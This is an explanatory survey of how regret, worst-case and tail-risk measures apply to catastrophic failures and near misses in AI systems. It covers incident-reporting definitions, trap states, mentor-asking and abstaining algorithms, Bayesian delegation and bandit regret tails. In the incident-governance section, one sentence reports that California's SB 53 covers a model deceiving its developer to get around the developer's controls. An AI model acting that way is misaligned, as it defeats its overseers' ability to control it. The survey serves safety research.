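# Regret, worst-case robustness and tail-risk measures for near misses and catastrophic failures in AI systems

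## Losses, near misses and catastrophes

Regret, worst-case loss and tail-risk measures describe how badly a decision-making system can fail. They come from decision theory, optimization and finance. Researchers now apply them to AI systems, whose developers want to know before deployment how likely a system is to do serious damage and how serious that damage might be.

Regret is how much worse a system did than a better policy would have done in the same environment. Worst-case loss is the most harm that can result under any of a stated set of conditions. Tail-risk measures describe how bad the worst outcomes are, for example the worst 1%. The choice of measure can change what a system does. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), a paper on planning and control, gives the example of a robot crossing rubble. If the robot plans only for the worst case, it may find no acceptable path, and if it considers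 only the average, it ignores how bad a path could turn out. The paper favors tail-risk measures because they let the designer adjust the degree of caution between these extremes.

### Policies and the losses they produce

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses actions from what it observes. In a self-driving car, the policy turns camera images and other sensor readings into steering and braking. A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is, higher being worse. (Much of the technical literature counts rewards, where higher is better; a loss is a reward with the sign reversed.)

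A policy's loss usually varies from one use to the next because the road, the user and chance vary. The distribution of losses is every possible loss with its probability. Its mean is the sum of each loss times its probability, and the average loss over many uses is usually close to it. A quantile is a cut-off that a stated share of outcomes exceeds. If a delivery robot is more than 30 minutes late on the worst 5% of its trips, 30 minutes is the cut-off for that 5%. The tail is the part of the distribution beyond such a cut-off, at the bad end.

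Loss distributions differ in how quickly their tails thin out. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss above 100, and every further 10 units of loss halve the probability. A loss above 200 then has a chance of about one in a million, and a loss above 1,000 has a negligible chance of less than one in 10^30. If instead each doubling of the loss divides the probability by four, a loss above 200 has a chance of 1 in 4,000, and a loss above 1,000 still has a chance of 1 in 100,000. This second distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a loss above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−λx) for every positive λ. An evaluator who has seen only losses below 100 has little evidence to tell the two cases apart.

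If the tail is heavy enough, even the mean becomes unusable because it can be infinite. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a system that can either act on an input or abstain. Abstaining yields a reward of 0. They cap the reward for acting at 1 but put no limit on the loss, on the grounds that catastrophic losses can be unbounded while gains usually level off. In one of their constructions, the loss from acting grows in proportion to the input's distance from familiar inputs. When that distance has an infinite mean, acting even once without first checking how unfamiliar the input is has an infinite expected loss.

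According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI evaluation optimizes and reports average performance, and an excellent average can hide rare, severe failures. The paper contrasts this with the approach of nuclear regulators, who require several independent layers of protection and an explicit analysis of uncertainty instead of a single best estimate. It adds that some people deliberately search for inputs that make AI systems fail, a problem that nuclear engineering largely lacks.

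### Three policies

Take three policies that do the same job. Policy A always loses 1. Policy B loses 0, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000. Policy C loses 0 with probability 98% and 20 with probability 2%. Their means are:

- A: 1
- B: 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1
- C: 0.02 × 20 = 0.4

B has by far the lowest mean loss of the three. Over 10,000 uses, the expected total loss is 10,000 for A, 4,000 for C and 1,000 for B. If the losses are sums of money that a large firm can absorb, the firm should choose B.

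Yet the chance that B loses 1,000 at least once in those 10,000 uses is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. In 50,000 uses, it is above 99%. Anyone who deploys B widely should expect the large loss to happen, even though B's mean loss is low.

The ranking also depends on setting the rare loss at 1,000. B's mean stays below C's as long as the rare loss is less than 4,000, and below A's as long as it is less than 10,000. If the rare loss represents a death, someone had to choose how many units a death counts for, and choosing 5,000 instead of 1,000 would reverse the order of B and C.

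### What makes a loss a catastrophe

One solution is to treat some losses as different in kind. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use "catastrophe" for any kind of irreparable harm. They point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake is too harmful. Under that assumption, a learner can try everything, see what works and make up its early losses later. The assumption fails when a car kills someone, because careful driving afterwards cannot make up for the death.

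Their model therefore multiplies probabilities instead of adding up losses. Each step has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and the system's performance is the product of these probabilities. For policy B over 10,000 uses, the product is about 37%, whatever number is assigned to the loss. For A and C it is 100%, provided that losses of 1 and 20 are recoverable. The drawback is that the model does not distinguish between A and C, or between any two policies that differ only in ordinary losses.

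In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, calls a behavior catastrophic if it "must never occur in the real world". It gives the destruction of all life on Earth as an example, and classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues, by contrast, count the crash of a robotic vehicle as a catastrophe, along with serious medical errors and discriminatory sentencing.

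The disagreement seems to be more about tolerance than about the harm itself. A pedestrian's death is irreparable, but societies accept some rate of road deaths, and a developer can reasonably aim to beat the rate of human drivers. If an event "must never occur", there is no acceptable rate to aim for. A regulator can also learn by counting fatal crashes across a large fleet, which is impossible for an event that would end all data collection the first time it happened.

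Defining catastrophe by irreparability alone would also include trivial losses, such as a broken vase. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use this example in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* to argue that a definition must account for degree. They compare a system's performance with two reference values. The baseline value is the value of the world if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which in their examples is roughly a world without the improvements people have made to it. A robot that breaks a vase ends up slightly below the baseline. Performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline toward the orthogonal value, because the system has undone more of those improvements.

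This supplies the missing scale, but the definition measures performance as an expected value, so a system that helps 9,999 times and ruins everything once may still score above the baseline, much as B scores above A. The definition works well for judging whether a way of building systems is catastrophic on the whole, but less well for rare failures.

A workable definition, adapted from Plaut and colleagues, is that a catastrophe is an outcome whose harm nobody can repair, so that later good performance does not offset it. The second half of the definition excludes the vase, because its owner can buy another and a year of good service outweighs the annoyance. The definition covers harms of very different scale, such as one death and the end of a civilization, so anyone who applies it has to say which harm they mean.

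### Near misses, minor harms and hazards

Catastrophes leave few data behind, so people who run dangerous systems have long studied the occasions on which one almost happened. A near miss is an event that could have caused the harm in question but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, place it in a sequence of stages that they draw from the literature on industrial safety:

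| Stage | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Conditions or capabilities in a system that enable it to cause harm | A model has a dangerous capability, which testers may discover |
| Hazardous situation | A hazard in an environment where it could cause harm | A developer releases that model to the public |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A model makes a political deepfake for a user, and social media platforms remove it before it spreads |
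| Harm event | An event in which the system did cause harm | A model produces a cyberweapon, and attackers use it |

A hazard is a condition, whereas a near miss is an event. If a car's software cannot recognize red lights, that is a hazard even while the car is in the garage. If the car then drives through a red light and hits nobody, that is a near miss. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" in its definition of an incident. Its editors use the term only for behavior that would have caused harm if not for other factors in the environment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) illustrates it with a case from the database in which Uber's autonomous cars ran red lights.

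A minor harm differs from a near miss, although the two are easy to confuse because both appear at the mild end of an accident record. A scratched bumper is a small loss that did occur. Running a red light on an empty street may cause no loss, but someone could have been killed. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from PSNet, a patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a near miss as indistinguishable from a preventable injury except for the outcome. In its example, a nurse hands one patient's pills to the other patient in the room, who notices that they are not his and does not take them. A confused patient might have swallowed them.

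In the running example, C's losses of 20 are minor harms. B's recorded losses are all zero, which is not enough to determine how many near misses B had, if any.

Definitions of a near miss differ on how the harm must have been averted. The nurse's error did no damage because the other patient happened to be alert. PSNet accepts early detection as well as luck, whereas Wei and Heim stress circumstances beyond the system's control. European cybersecurity law puts more emphasis on deliberate prevention. *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) reports that the NIS2 directive defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services "but that was successfully prevented". The difference matters a lot for forecasting accidents, because a safeguard that stopped one failure will probably stop the next one like it, while luck gives no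 such assurance. A count that mixes the two will overstate the danger in a system with good safeguards or understate it in one that has merely been lucky.

Near misses are worth this effort because they are so common. In the conference version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2026) cite a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% minor or temporary harm and 82% none. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. It is unknown whether the ratio is similar for AI.

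This is partly because record-keepers do not agree on what to record. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* limits "incident" to events that led to actual harm and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it, so a near miss in Wei and Heim's sense counts as a hazard. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that the EU AI Act's category of "serious incident" also excludes near misses. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, includes some events that precede any harm. One example is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues also note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but no widely adopted system does so for AI.

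### What a useful measure must do

The value of a useful measure should get clearly worse when an irreparable outcome becomes possible or more likely, and a long run of good results should not cancel the change. The mean fails this test for policy B.

The measure also has to register near misses. Two cars with spotless accident records should not receive the same value if one of them has been running red lights at night. Any formula that takes only realized losses as input will treat the two cars alike, however much weight it puts on the tail, so the evaluator must also observe how close each car came to an accident. Plaut and colleagues remark that in the real world one sees whether a catastrophe occurred but not how probable it was, though they allow that close calls are sometimes detectable.

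Finally, it must be possible to estimate the measure before deployment. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues question how far this is possible for general-purpose AI, since many risks depend on context and may become apparent only in use. They propose collecting reports of harms and near misses after release. This is sensible for ordinary product faults, but a catastrophe would already have happened by the time it was reported.

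Rarity makes the problem worse even when the tests perfectly resemble real use. Suppose an evaluator runs policy B 1,000 times. There is about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the measured mean is 0 and B looks flawless. If one failure occurs, the measured mean is 1, which equals A's and is ten times B's true value. The 1,000 runs cannot produce the correct figure of 0.1. B's failure is common by the standards of this field. The Alignment Research Center is concerned with failures so rare that billions of samples might not contain one.

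## Regret when a mistake cannot be undone

Regret measures a system against a stated alternative. Suppose the system loses ℓ_t at step t and the comparison policy loses ℓ*_t in the same environment. The system's cumulative regret over T steps is

R_T = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_T) − (ℓ*_1 + ℓ*_2 + … + ℓ*_T)

The time horizon, T, is the number of steps. The comparison policy is usually the best one for someone who already knows how the environment works. Papers that count rewards subtract the system's total reward from the comparison policy's, which gives the same number.

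A learner starts out ignorant, so its regret normally grows with T, and the rate of growth matters. If regret is linear, say 0.1 × T, the learner keeps losing 0.1 per step however long it runs. Regret is sublinear if R_T / T goes to zero as T grows. For example, a regret of √T rises from 100 after 10,000 steps to 1,000 after a million, while the average per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses the common criterion that a class of problems is learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on it.

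### Why the usual guarantees need recoverable mistakes

Most algorithms with regret guarantees rely on the assumption that no single mistake is too harmful, and researchers make this assumption in several ways.

The simplest approach to regret is to assume that actions have no lasting effects. In standard online learning, inputs arrive one after another, and the evaluator scores the learner and the comparison policy on the same series. A bad action adds at most one step's loss to the regret, because it cannot leave the learner with worse inputs than the comparison policy.

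Other work resets the system after each episode. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives an example with episodes of H steps, in which only one of N possible first actions is valid. If the system chooses it, it earns 1 per step. Any other first action sends it to a "cemetery" state, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode, which adds H to its regret. A system that tries the actions in turn until it finds the valid one fails at most N − 1 times, so its total regret stays below N × H over any number of episodes. This is a good result for a program that restarts after a crash, but for a surgical robot it would mean up to N − 1 dead patients. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, observes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret of this kind, over broad enough classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

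Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, do not use resets but assume that the system can always get back to any state it has left. They study Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state. The diameter D is the average number of steps the quickest route takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. With S states and A actions, their algorithm has a regret of at most about D × S × √(A × T) over T steps, leaving out logarithmic factors. A single state with no exit makes D infinite, so the bound no longer limits the regret.

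The assumption can also be part of the definition of success. Asymptotic optimality requires only that a system's expected future reward approach the best still attainable from its current position. A system stuck in a state that gives 0 reward forever meets this requirement, since every policy does equally well there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents with this property must "try everything" infinitely often. Unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes every conceivable event or loses the ability to cause it. Since the agent's own destruction is one such event, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

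Leike and colleagues study Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. They prove that this method is asymptotically optimal on average for any countable class of environments, including those with traps. To prove sublinear regret, they also need to assume recoverability, which means roughly that no past behavior leaves the learner permanently worse off than if it had followed the optimal policy.

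Without recoverability, even full knowledge of the environment may not prevent high regret. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a policy that is optimal for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less, can have linear regret. Suppose one action yields a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards, another yields 0.4 per step forever, and the system weights each step half as much as the one before. It values the first action at 1 and the second at 0.8, so it takes the first and has a regret of about 0.4 × T after T steps.

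### A trap with two possible outcomes

A small example shows why no algorithm can avoid the problem. A system has T steps and two actions. The familiar action gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and the other has never been tried. In the good environment, the untried action gives a reward of 1 per step forever. In the bad environment, it leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. Let q be the probability that the system tries the unknown action at the start.

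- In the good environment, the best policy earns T. A system that sticks to the familiar action earns 0.9 × T, so the expected regret is (1 − q) × 0.1 × T.
- In the bad environment, the best policy earns 0.9 × T. A system that tries the unknown action earns 0, so the expected regret is q × 0.9 × T.

Raising q lowers the first figure and raises the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.1, where both are 0.09 × T. The best randomized choice therefore has a worst-case regret of 90 over 1,000 steps and 90,000 over a million. The average never falls below 0.09 per step.

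Waiting does not help, because the familiar action yields no information about the unknown one. A system that tries the unknown action halfway through has a regret of 0.05 × T in the good environment and 0.45 × T in the bad one, the same as its expected regret if it had tossed a fair coin at the start to decide whether to try it. A better familiar action lowers the worst-case regret, but the regret still grows linearly with T. If the familiar action pays 0.99, the same calculation gives q = 0.01 and a worst-case regret of 0.0099 × T.

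The policy with q = 0.1 accepts a 10% chance of permanent ruin in the bad environment to avoid missing a gain of 0.1 per step in the good one. A policy chosen to minimize worst-case loss would never take the unknown action.

Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly. In Kosoy's example, one action gives a reward of 1 per step and the other leads to zero reward forever, and a second environment swaps the two. Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of these environments. Avoiding this requires knowledge about the environment that does not come from trying actions. A person who can do the task already has such knowledge, and the problem is how to pass it to the system.

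### Average regret and the total chance of disaster

Traps make sublinear regret unattainable, and even where it is attainable, it can be the wrong goal. Suppose each step carries some probability of catastrophe, the comparison policy carries none, and regret counts that probability as the step's loss. The table gives the results for three levels of risk over 10,000 steps.

| Risk per step | Total regret | Average regret | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
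|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√T, or 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.01 | Practically 100% |
| 1/T, or 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 63% |
| 1/T², or 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.01% |

Average regret goes to zero in all three rows as T grows. In the top row, the chance of disaster approaches 100%. In the middle row, the chance of getting through all T steps is (1 − 1/T)^T, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, so the chance of disaster stays near 63% for any long horizon. Only the bottom row has subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero, and the total chance of disaster goes to zero only in that row.

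Part of the problem is that the table counts only the immediate loss from each risky step, as standard online learning does. If a catastrophe instead ends all future reward, a system that earns 1 per step until a catastrophe, with a risk of 1/T at each step, earns about 0.63 × T on average. Its regret is about 0.37 × T, which is linear in T, so the danger is visible in the regret. The regret approach could be repaired either by also requiring the total probability of catastrophe to vanish or by letting regret include everything the system loses by ending up in a worse state. Plaut and various co-authors have tried both.

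### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues took the first route in their 2024 paper, whose objective multiplies the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe. The model works as follows:

1. At each step t, the system observes an input x_t, which is a list of n numbers describing its situation.
2. It either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, such as a human driver in a self-driving car. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the system does that.
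3. The action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The system never sees this number.

Regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus the system's. Expected regret must go to zero as T grows, for any payoffs and any mentor. The number of questions must also grow sublinearly in T, so that the system asks about an ever smaller share of its inputs.

A mentor's advice about one input would be useless for the next if inputs had nothing in common. The paper therefore assumes local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for one input works almost as well for a similar input. Formally, for any two inputs x and x′, the payoffs in x of the mentor's action for x and the mentor's action for x′ differ by at most L × (the distance between x and x′), for some constant L.

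Even so, the authors prove that, in general, any algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions has worst-case expected regret approaching 1, the maximum when the mentor never fails. The system can therefore be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe. This holds even if the inputs are independent random points between 0 and 1 and the algorithm knows L and all the inputs in advance.

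The proof cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk that rises to a peak in the middle and falls back to zero at the edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never receive a question, and the system can only guess in those. A wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which local generalization permits because the sections are narrow. But the system guesses wrong on about 45% of all steps, so the risks add up to about 11, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is around 1 in 77,000.

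The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With fewer than 1,000 sections, the system could ask about every one, and with a million, wrong guesses would do too little harm to matter.

### When a few questions are enough

The construction depends on a mentor whose behavior can follow any pattern at all, with more pieces as T grows. The positive theorem rules this out. It assumes that the system knows a class of policies to which the mentor's policy belongs, and that the class is simple enough for ordinary online learning. Either of two conditions will do:

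- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are smooth. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. Smooth inputs do not concentrate too heavily on any small region.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity. The inputs may then be anything, even the choices of an adversary.

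The class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than c meters", with one rule for each value of c, has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, so it meets the first condition but not the second.

Under either condition, the paper gives an algorithm with subconstant regret and a sublinear number of questions. The first part of the algorithm is Hedge, a standard learning method that keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and picks a policy at random according to the weights. This limits how often the system departs from what the mentor would do. The second part finds the nearest earlier input on which the mentor recommended the action the system now proposes. If that input is too far away, the system asks the mentor. Because of local generalization, this limits how much harm any one mistake can do.

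Ignoring constants and logarithms, if each input is a single number (n = 1) and the system runs for a million steps (T = 10^6), it makes on the order of 100 mistakes. Each carries a risk of at most about 1 in 10,000, so the total risk is at most about 1%. The system asks about 100,000 questions, on a tenth of all steps. As T grows, total risk shrinks like T^(−1/3) and the number of questions grows like T^(5/6).

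The rates worsen quickly as inputs become richer. When an input consists of n numbers, the total risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)). At n = 10, reaching 1% would take about 10^42 steps by the same rough estimate, and a camera image contains far more than ten numbers. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle under its assumptions, but these rates are too slow to certify a real vehicle. The theorem also bounds only expected regret, so a few runs could still go very badly.

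"Subconstant regret" means that the total risk over a whole run goes to zero as the planned length of the run, T, increases. The total still cannot shrink during a run. The algorithm uses T to set its parameters, so a system built for a longer run needs a closer match before it acts alone. The proven rate is the same whether regret is defined by the sum of payoffs or by their product.

Local generalization is also necessary. Without it, any departure from the mentor's action could make catastrophe certain, so the system would have to avoid every mistake. The paper proves that this is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

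The guarantee is useful only if the mentor is safe. Policy B from the previous section would be a poor mentor because it has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps, and a system with zero regret relative to B does no better. If the mentor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero, subconstant regret is trivial to achieve and useless. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where there is none, it may be better to give up the application. That seems right for surgery, where competent surgeons exist, but it is less helpful for tasks that no human has ever done safely.

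### Rewards in an irreversible environment

A self-driving car can avoid catastrophe by never leaving the garage, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to systems that must also do something useful. The environment is now a Markov decision process with possibly infinitely many states, some of which the system may be unable to leave, and nobody resets the system.

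Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the system's, where each total comes from the states that follow from that agent's own actions. If the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the system falls into one that gives 0 forever, the regret after T steps is T − 1. The paper calls this choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Under a definition that compared the two only in the states the system visits, regret would not grow after the first step.

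The new assumption is local generalization for the environment's behavior, meaning that following the mentor's advice from a similar state must lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. If rewards also satisfy local generalization, regret in reward is provably at most T + 1 times the summed regret in the catastrophe model. The factor of about T arises because one wrong turn can reduce reward by up to 1 at every remaining step. This is another reason to require subconstant regret. If the total probability of a wrong turn merely levels off at 5%, the expected loss of reward can still be 0.05 × T.

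The argument relies on the learner never seeing the payoffs. Its behavior must therefore meet the catastrophe bound for every admissible payoff function at once, including functions that track the probability of drifting away from the states the mentor would have reached. Staying safe in one particular environment does not guarantee a high reward there.

Under the earlier conditions on the policy class, the final theorem guarantees that regret and the number of questions both grow sublinearly, roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). According to the authors, it is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. Ignoring constants, the number of questions over a million steps is about 32,000 for n = 1 and over 500,000 for n = 10.

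According to the paper, the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Part of it takes a lot of computation, and the system must fully observe its state and know the mentor's policy class. The algorithm also needs perfect measurements of how far a state is from familiar ones. In the paper's example, an X-ray might show a 3 mm or a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a distance measure based on size alone would treat these two very different cases as similar. The safety of the whole scheme depends on reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is a major open problem in machine learning.

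They also leave open how a system could learn caution from bad experiences short of catastrophe, as a person does after serious food poisoning. In their model, all information comes from the mentor.

### Abstaining instead of asking

Providing a mentor for every deployed system would be costly, and a mentor may not be available in time. Liaw and Plaut's model has no mentor. For each input, the system either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts by following an existing policy that works well on familiar inputs. It has to learn for itself how far from those inputs it can trust the policy.

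In this bandit problem, an action affects its own reward but not later inputs, which are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Zero is the most familiar input, where acting has a positive reward, and distance from zero measures unfamiliarity. The reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance, so a policy can become dangerous only gradually as inputs become less familiar. An agent that abstains doesn't learn what reward it would have received for acting.

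Caution is necessary in this model because a single careless first action can have an infinite expected loss, but caution can also fail. Suppose every input lies at distance T, and acting either always gives a reward of 1 or always causes a loss of about L × T. The system cannot know which without acting. Acting once to find out risks a loss proportional to the horizon, while never acting may miss a reward of 1 on every step, so regret is linear either way, as in the trap example.

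When familiar inputs do occur, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around zero and abstains everywhere else. The region's radius is ln T, the natural logarithm of the horizon. The algorithm divides the region into small cubes and acts in each cube until it is highly confident from the rewards there that acting is harmful, then abstains in that cube permanently. For a million steps the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 the expected loss from one exploratory action is at most about 14, which is small enough for the algorithm to risk deliberately.

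The resulting regret bound has two terms. The first, for learning inside the region, grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), which is again close to linear when n is large. The second, which accounts for the opportunities the system passes up, is T times the probability that an input falls outside the region. Both are sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs, but the second shrinks very slowly relative to T if inputs have a heavy tail. When the probability of a distance above r is 1/r, the system in this example still abstains on about 7% of inputs after a million steps.

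The result has several limits when applied to catastrophes. The target is sublinear regret, so the total harm from exploration may keep growing. A loss of T ruins a run of T steps, but a long enough run makes up for any loss, and the authors acknowledge that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable. They suggest inescapable trap states as an alternative. The algorithm also needs to know L and how noisy the rewards are. Most importantly, the result assumes that abstaining is always safe. A diagnostic program can decline to answer, but a car at speed on a motorway has no equivalent safe option.

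### Bayesian learners that delegate

In the models above, the system decides when to seek help or hold back by measuring how far an input is from familiar ones. Earlier work by Kosoy and by Cohen and Hutter uses Bayesian inference instead. The system starts with a set of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes more.

Kosoy's system can let an advisor choose any single action. Each of its N hypotheses describes an environment with finitely many states and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor must be "sane": it never takes an action that leads into a trap, and it takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The system repeatedly samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it has not ruled out. If under at least one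 of them the advisor would never take that action in that state, the system delegates, because the action might lead into a trap.

Regret is measured against the optimal policy instead of the advisor's. A safe but mediocre advisor is therefore enough for the system to become nearly optimal, a guarantee that the mentor models lack. The system's safety, however, depends entirely on the advisor.

Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ). The bound on regret grows like h^(3/4), and the bound on the number of delegations grows like h^(1/4). With h = 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constant factors. Those factors are large because both bounds also grow like N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. Even with only 100 hypotheses, the regret bound is below the trivial limit of h only for horizons beyond about 10^12. Kosoy expects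 that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states. The bounds also require one of the hypotheses to be true, which is a strong assumption when the list is short.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world-models, which can include every computable environment. Their agent ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Since such an agent would rarely explore, it can defer to a mentor. It does so at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own reward, and always when that estimate is zero.

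The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for example a kind of disaster that nobody thought to describe to the agent. One of the world-models matches the true world except that all reward stops forever once E occurs. Until E occurs, this model predicts every observation as well as the true one does, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough, it stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that would immediately cause E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

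The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β) / w, where w is the prior probability of the copy. If w is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Letting the mentor take every action for a period can raise the probability of the true world-model, but not the copy's probability relative to it. Because w tends to be small for disasters that take a long description, protection is weakest against complicated disasters. The result applies equally to harmless or welcome novelties, so the agent will avoid those too.

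Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking goes to zero. The agent does more than imitate the mentor. For example, if heads pays 1, tails pays 0.5 and the mentor tosses a fair coin, the agent comes to choose heads more than half the time. But "at least as well" compares what the two would earn from the agent's current position onward, and Plaut and colleagues (2025) object that this leaves out the loss from any trap the agent has already entered. In Cohen and Hutter's design, any guarantee against traps has to come from the separate theorem about unprecedented events.

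They give no rate at which any of this happens. Cohen and Hutter explain that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments, and that the strongest form of optimality attainable there is an open problem. Their agent can be computed only with very simple sets of world-models. Plaut and colleagues used distances instead of Bayesian inference partly to avoid this difficulty, but they think it is too early to abandon the Bayesian approach.

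## Rare large regret behind a small average

Most of the guarantees in the previous section bound expected regret, the average over all possible runs. A single run can be far worse than that average, even in a problem without traps. Researchers have studied this in most detail for the multi-armed bandit, one of the simplest problems in which a system must learn by trial and error.

### The bandit and the least possible regret

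A multi-armed bandit has K actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. At each of T steps, the system plays one arm and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution, which is unknown at the start. The system's choices don't change these distributions. On a website, for example, the arms could be versions of an advertisement and the steps could be visitors.

Let Δ_i be the gap between the best arm's mean reward and arm i's, and N_i the number of times the system plays arm i. Regret is the sum of N_i × Δ_i over all arms. This definition excludes random variation in individual rewards, so a system that always plays the best arm has zero regret whatever rewards it receives.

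Some regret is unavoidable, because the system has to play an inferior arm often enough to rule it out. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, established how often. Their bound covers algorithms whose expected regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in a given class, which excludes a rule such as "always play arm 1". For large T, such an algorithm must play each inferior arm at least about

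ln T / d(μ_i, μ*)

times on average, where μ_i is the arm's mean reward and μ* is the best arm's. The quantity d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one reward from arm i helps to tell it apart from an arm with mean μ*. After n plays, the chance that an arm with mean μ* would have produced a record like arm i's is about e^(−n × d). The bound is the n at which this chance falls to 1/T. Since wrongly dismissing the best arm can cost an amount proportional to T, a chance of 1/T keeps the expected cost of that error roughly constant.

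Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 0.1 and 0, and both rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Then d is 0.1² / 2 = 0.005. Over a million steps, ln T is 13.8, so the system must play the inferior arm about 2,760 times, for an expected regret of about 276. The largest possible regret is 100,000.

Several algorithms attain this minimum, including Thompson sampling and KL-UCB. For each arm, KL-UCB computes the highest mean still compatible with the arm's record, and it plays the arm with the highest value. If two arms have the same average reward, the one with fewer plays gets the higher value.

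### A tail that falls like 1/x

Regret varies from run to run, so it has a distribution with a tail. In typical runs of the two-arm example, regret roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of 276 and a standard deviation of about 105. A regret of 50,000, which means playing the wrong arm half the time, is more than 470 standard deviations above the mean, so its probability under a normal distribution is effectively zero.

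Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that the real tail is much heavier. Their theorem applies to any algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins bound exactly, provided the class of reward distributions meets a condition explained below. If N_2 is the number of plays of the second-best arm, then as T grows,

ln P(N_2 > x) / ln x → −1

for all x between T^γ and (1 − γ) × T, where γ is any fixed number between 0 and 1. The chance that regret exceeds x therefore falls roughly like 1/x, until x approaches the maximum possible. This is true of every problem in the class, not just the hardest ones.

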